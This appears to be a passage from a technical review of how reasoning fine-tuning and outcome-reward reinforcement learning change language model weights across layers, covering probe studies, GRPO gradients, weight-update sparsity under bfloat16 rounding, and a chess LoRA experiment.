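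According to this study, fine-tuning adapted features shared by the base and reasoning models to reasoning, and suppressed some that only the base model had. Blocking the gradient from the shared features during training eliminated reasoning, while blocking it from the base-only features left reasoning intact. However, if there are many more shared features, blocking them would prevent nearly all learning, so a convincing control would block equal numbers of each. Strengthening the features that the researchers identified as causing reasoning improved base models by only 3.46%.

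*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* supports the idea that training reuses mechanisms already in the base model. It identifies a direction in the hidden states of the base Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this direction to the hidden states of the distilled reasoning model makes that model backtrack. The direction has no such effect in the base model, according to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme. Training apparently taught other parts of the network to respond to an existing signal, and those parts could be in any layer after the one where the signal appears.

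Training can also create new reasoning components, in addition to reusing those in the base model. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* reports reasoning features that exist only in the distilled versions of Qwen models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also describes work in which supervised fine-tuning and distillation produced new attention heads that contribute to reasoning.

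### Changes that appear while the model writes

Comparing models on a fixed text may miss their most important difference, the text they write. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B at different stages of training. They trained probes to pick the right answer from the model's state after it had read the question and at points along its written solution. The tasks were logic puzzles (ZebraPuzzle), long deductions (MuseD), MATH problems and HaluEval, a factual task that needs little reasoning.

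The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, of any version over the base model on true-or-false questions. The puzzles and deductions are from the hardest level.

| Task | Probe accuracy before writing | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| MuseD | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MATH | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| HaluEval | 2.42 | 10.81 |

Training improved written answers much more than it improved what a probe could read before the model answered. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because a base model can also lose points by failing to give a valid answer, while a probe always gives one. On the multiple-choice version of HaluEval, the accuracy of written answers rose by 32.15 points, even though the task needs little reasoning.

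As the models wrote out their reasoning, probe accuracy changed little on HaluEval. It changed substantially on the harder reasoning tasks, where probes could read the final answers most accurately from the strong reasoning models. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model traces written by other versions. Its probe accuracy then followed the pattern of the model that wrote the trace more closely than its own usual one. Rows of dots and traces about irrelevant problems didn't help, even when they were as long as the real traces. A trace from DeepSeek-R1 also improved the states of the untrained base model.

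The content of the trace therefore seems to matter more than the differences in weights between the models that process it. This fits another finding in the survey by Hu and colleagues, that reasoning models effectively use about as many layers as their base models. Their gains therefore seem to come from longer text and not from deeper processing of each token. If training mainly teaches a model to write better steps, the layers that carry out each step may need to change very little, and the necessary adjustments could be in any layers that influence the choice of the next token. The probes can't identify those layers because they read only the final layer's state.

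## Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer changes every layer's weights by a similar amount. Several studies report that it leaves most weights unchanged, but much of that effect comes from rounding. The changes do concentrate in certain kinds of matrix and in certain rows and columns, but not in a group of reasoning layers.

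### One score for every token

With an outcome reward, the policy gradient is A · Σ ∇ log p(token), so every token in an output gets the same weight, the advantage A. GRPO computes A by subtracting the average reward of the outputs sampled for the same question from the output's reward, then dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one of four outputs is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right output and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the question has no effect on the model's parameters.

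The example question is "Mia has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 4. How many are left?" In one of the wrong outputs, the mistake is in the second step. The last column shows a simple alternative that gives +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one.

| Text the model wrote | Right? | Weight with an outcome reward | Weight with a reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24. | Yes | −0.58 | +1 |
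| 24 − 4 = 18. | No | −0.58 | −1 |
| Answer: 18 | No | −0.58 | −1 |

The outcome reward makes the correct multiplication less likely, and the step reward makes it more likely. However, step rewards require a reliable way to judge the steps, while an outcome reward requires only the final answer.

Over many outputs, an outcome reward can still separate good steps from bad ones. Suppose the model multiplies correctly half the time, and its final answer is right 80% of the time after a correct multiplication and 10% of the time after a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.45. Outputs with the correct step average 0.35 above that, and those with the wrong step average 0.35 below, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For an opening phrase that doesn't affect the answer, the average difference is zero.

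This sorting is slow when a step has little effect on success. If a step raises the chance of success from 45% to 46%, it takes about 2,500 traces to reduce the noise in its average reward to one percentage point, the size of the effect.

### Uncertain tokens have larger gradients

The tokens in a trace share one advantage, but their gradients differ in size. As in supervised training, the gradient at the output step is small when the model was nearly certain of its token. If p_i is the probability of token i, the gradient's average squared length is

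1 − Σ over i of p_i²

If the model gives one possible token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the result is 0.02. If it gives two possible tokens 50% each, the result is 0.5, about 25 times as much. In a trace with 90 near-certain tokens and 10 evenly split ones, the 10 evenly split tokens contribute about 74% of the total.

A minority of tokens can therefore provide most of the gradient, but not all of that gradient is useful. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when the choice has no effect on the answer, and such a token adds only noise. The choice between adding and subtracting matters much more. The important tokens probably also change during training, since Hu and colleagues describe studies in which models learned basic skills quickly and only later learned the planning words that connect them.

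This is a concentration over positions in the text. Each token's gradient still reaches every layer through the residual stream.

### Few stored weights change, but in every layer

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights stayed the same, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

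The team mapped the changes by layer for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and PRIME, which uses rewards for individual steps. With both methods, a similar share of the weights changed in nearly all the matrices in all the layers. The layer normalisation weights, however, hardly changed.

Neither map comes from GRPO with an outcome reward. But *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning over slow networks, shows the same pattern in individual training steps. Every layer receives updates, and only a small fraction of each matrix changes.

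Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%.

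The team also reports that the two versions had nearly identical weights, with every difference below 10⁻⁴. The low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, makes this result less impressive. A weight that moves by the full learning rate at every step needs 200 steps in one direction to move 10⁻⁴, so many weights may never have moved that far in either run.

Training the same number of randomly chosen weights would have been a useful control. Every layer contains some of the selected weights, so the experiment doesn't suggest that training a few layers would be enough.

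So few weights may change because of the training text rather than the reward. When the team used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. When they used DPO on responses unlike the model's own, only about 7% stayed the same. They conclude that few weights change mainly when the model is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability. The runs also differ in other ways, including the learning rate, which could explain part of the contrast.

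The results allow a rough comparison of how much of a model changes under step rewards and under outcome rewards. PRIME, which used step rewards, left 77.0% of the weights unchanged, between the 68.5% and 86.0% for the two GRPO models, which used outcome rewards. The three models had different starting points and training data, which could easily hide a real difference. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same questions with each kind of reward and compare them layer by layer.

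### Rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that a stored weight w changes only if the update is larger than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, the weight would need about 26 full-sized steps in the same direction to change.

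They trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but each step left about 99% of the 16-bit weights unchanged. The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates build up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured that copy in a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement learning setups and found that more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed.

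The way researchers count changes matters too. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring 16-bit values are closer together than that, so a stored weight can change without counting as changed. Their own figures show how much the choice matters for some models:

| Model and training method | Unchanged (%), tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged (%), tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
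|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 52.5 | 80.8 |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8 | 96.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 87.6 | 95.2 |

Rounding doesn't explain everything, though. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. For each pair of runs, they took one layer in the middle of the model and divided the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. For the query matrix, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the attention matrices.

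To find the source of this pattern, the team rotated the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. The overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. The arrangement of the original weights therefore influences which ones reinforcement learning changes. Rounding could still explain some of this, because a rotation also changes the size of each weight, which affects how large an update must be to change its stored value.

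### The report that 97.8% of weights change

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-14B with two versions fine-tuned on another model's solutions and a third trained by GRPO with rewards for correct answers. About 97.8% of the weights had changed in each of the three.

A different training recipe can't explain why the team's results conflict with the other studies. The team used models that Huan and colleagues had published, and Zhu and colleagues appear to have measured the same ones. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed 81.2% of the weights and reinforcement learning changed 31.7%.

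The threshold can't explain it either. Zhu and colleagues counted every difference between the stored 16-bit values, however small, so any other threshold could only lower the count.

Precision could explain the percentage. If Bai and colleagues compared 32-bit weights, they would have counted changes that disappear in the 16-bit format. They don't say which format they used. But a difference in precision wouldn't explain two other results:

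- The total size of the change is almost the same in all three models, between 29,034 and 29,462. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than the reinforcement learning run, for about the same number of steps, so their weights should have moved much further.
- Exactly 55.23% of the normalisation weights changed in each of the three models, although Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely touches them.

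Both results could come from comparing the trained models with the wrong starting model, such as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B instead of the base version. All three trained models would then be about equally far from it, whatever their training had done. This is only a guess, but the figures contain at least one other error. The team reports 1.44 billion changed weights, but 97.8% of a 14-billion-parameter model would be about ten times that. The result is therefore poor evidence that supervised and reinforcement training change a model to the same extent.

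### Chess with written and silent reasoning

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) reports how much each layer changed in two reinforcement learning runs, one of which replaced some of the written reasoning with internal vectors. Both runs used Qwen3-14B with LoRA adapters on seven matrices in each of its 40 layers. The model first learned from 12,002 chess positions with written explanations, after which 38% of its moves were legal.

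In one run, the model kept writing full explanations during GRPO, and the share of legal moves rose to 52%. In the other, Kshirsagar first trained the model to replace two of the five sections of each explanation with four "silent" vectors, which it fed back to itself as input. This raised the share of legal moves to 48%, and GRPO then raised it to 61%. In both runs, the reward was −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate, and up to 1 for a legal move, depending on its quality. Neither model got better at finding the best move, which it chose about 10% of the time, roughly as often as random legal play would.

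The policy gradient has no term for the silent positions, since the model doesn't choose a token there. Even so, the written and silent runs hardly differ in which layers learn. The effective number of layers, calculated from the size of the change in each layer, is 39.4 out of 40 for the written run and 39.2 for the silent one. In both, the changes are slightly larger towards the output. If a score on every written step determined which layers learn, the two runs might be expected to differ more.

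These runs aren't a clean comparison of training with and without written steps. In the silent run, the model still wrote three sections. That run also started from a different version of the model and had fewer updates at a lower learning rate. There was only one run of each kind, and LoRA limited which weights could change.

The silent vectors contributed little after training. When Kshirsagar replaced them with one fixed vector for every position, the share of legal moves stayed at 58%; with random vectors of the same length, it was 60%. The improvement must therefore come mostly from weights that work regardless of what the vectors contain.

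### Concentrated by type of matrix, spread over depth

The changes in the silent run are much less even across the kinds of matrix. The table compares each kind's share of the squared change with its share of the weights in a layer, calculated from the model's dimensions:

| Matrix | Part of the layer | Share of squared change (%) | Share of weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | MLP | 56.5 | 27.0 |
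| Up | MLP | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| Down | MLP | 10.9 | 27.0 |
| Query | Attention | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Output | Attention | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Key | Attention | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Value | Attention | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Kshirsagar emphasises that 86.2% of the change is in the MLPs. But the MLPs hold 81% of the weights, so this is close to what an even spread would give. The gate matrix is what stands out, with twice its share. In this kind of MLP, the layer computes

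MLP(x) = W_down · [φ(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x)]

where φ is a fixed function and × multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. W_up computes a set of values from the input, and W_gate controls how much of each value gets through. Changing the gate can therefore make a layer use existing features in new situations. That would fit the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, although this experiment doesn't test it.

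Every layer has its own gate matrix, so the change can be concentrated in the gates and still be spread across the layers. If all 40 layers changed equally and had the mix in the table, each would have 2.5% of the total change, including 1.4 percentage points in its gate. Learning would then look concentrated if a study reported the change only by kind of matrix, and uniform if it reported the change only by layer.

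Within each matrix, the change lies mostly along a few directions. Kshirsagar applied the formula for the effective number of layers to the squared singular values of each change and found an average of 2.5 effective directions out of a possible 32. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The two results are compatible because ordinary rank counts every direction with any change, however small, and rounding to 16 bits adds tiny errors across a matrix. Training without LoRA also has no built-in limit on rank.

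The two chess runs changed each layer by similar relative amounts but in different directions. The average cosine similarity between their changes was 0.052 in the first 27 layers and −0.011 in the last 13. Kshirsagar describes this as a divergence in the final third of the network. The changes had very little similarity in the earlier layers either, though even 0.05 is higher than would usually be expected for two unrelated changes of this size. The final layers are closest to the output, so the difference there may reflect the different text the two models learned to write.

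### Small additions throughout the network

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a very small addition to a base model might achieve much of the same effect. One such addition is a steering vector, a fixed vector v that training adds to the residual stream h at a given layer, for every token:

h ← h + v

The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain a solution and can only push the model towards a way of working. Hu and colleagues' survey reports that Sinii and colleagues trained such vectors to make base models reason, and found that the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the whole network rather than concentrated in particular layers.

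The survey also describes a study by Ward and colleagues that trained a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA addition, which has only 10,240 trainable numbers for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix. The adapter was enough to induce reasoning, and the researchers found interpretable features in it. Because the adapter covered all the layers, the study shows that reasoning training can work with few parameters but leaves open whether it can work with few layers.

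The effects of training look more concentrated when measured by attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. According to Hu and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that GRPO activated far fewer heads than supervised fine-tuning and distillation did. This finding is compatible with weight changes in every layer, because a small change in an early layer can activate a head in a much later one.
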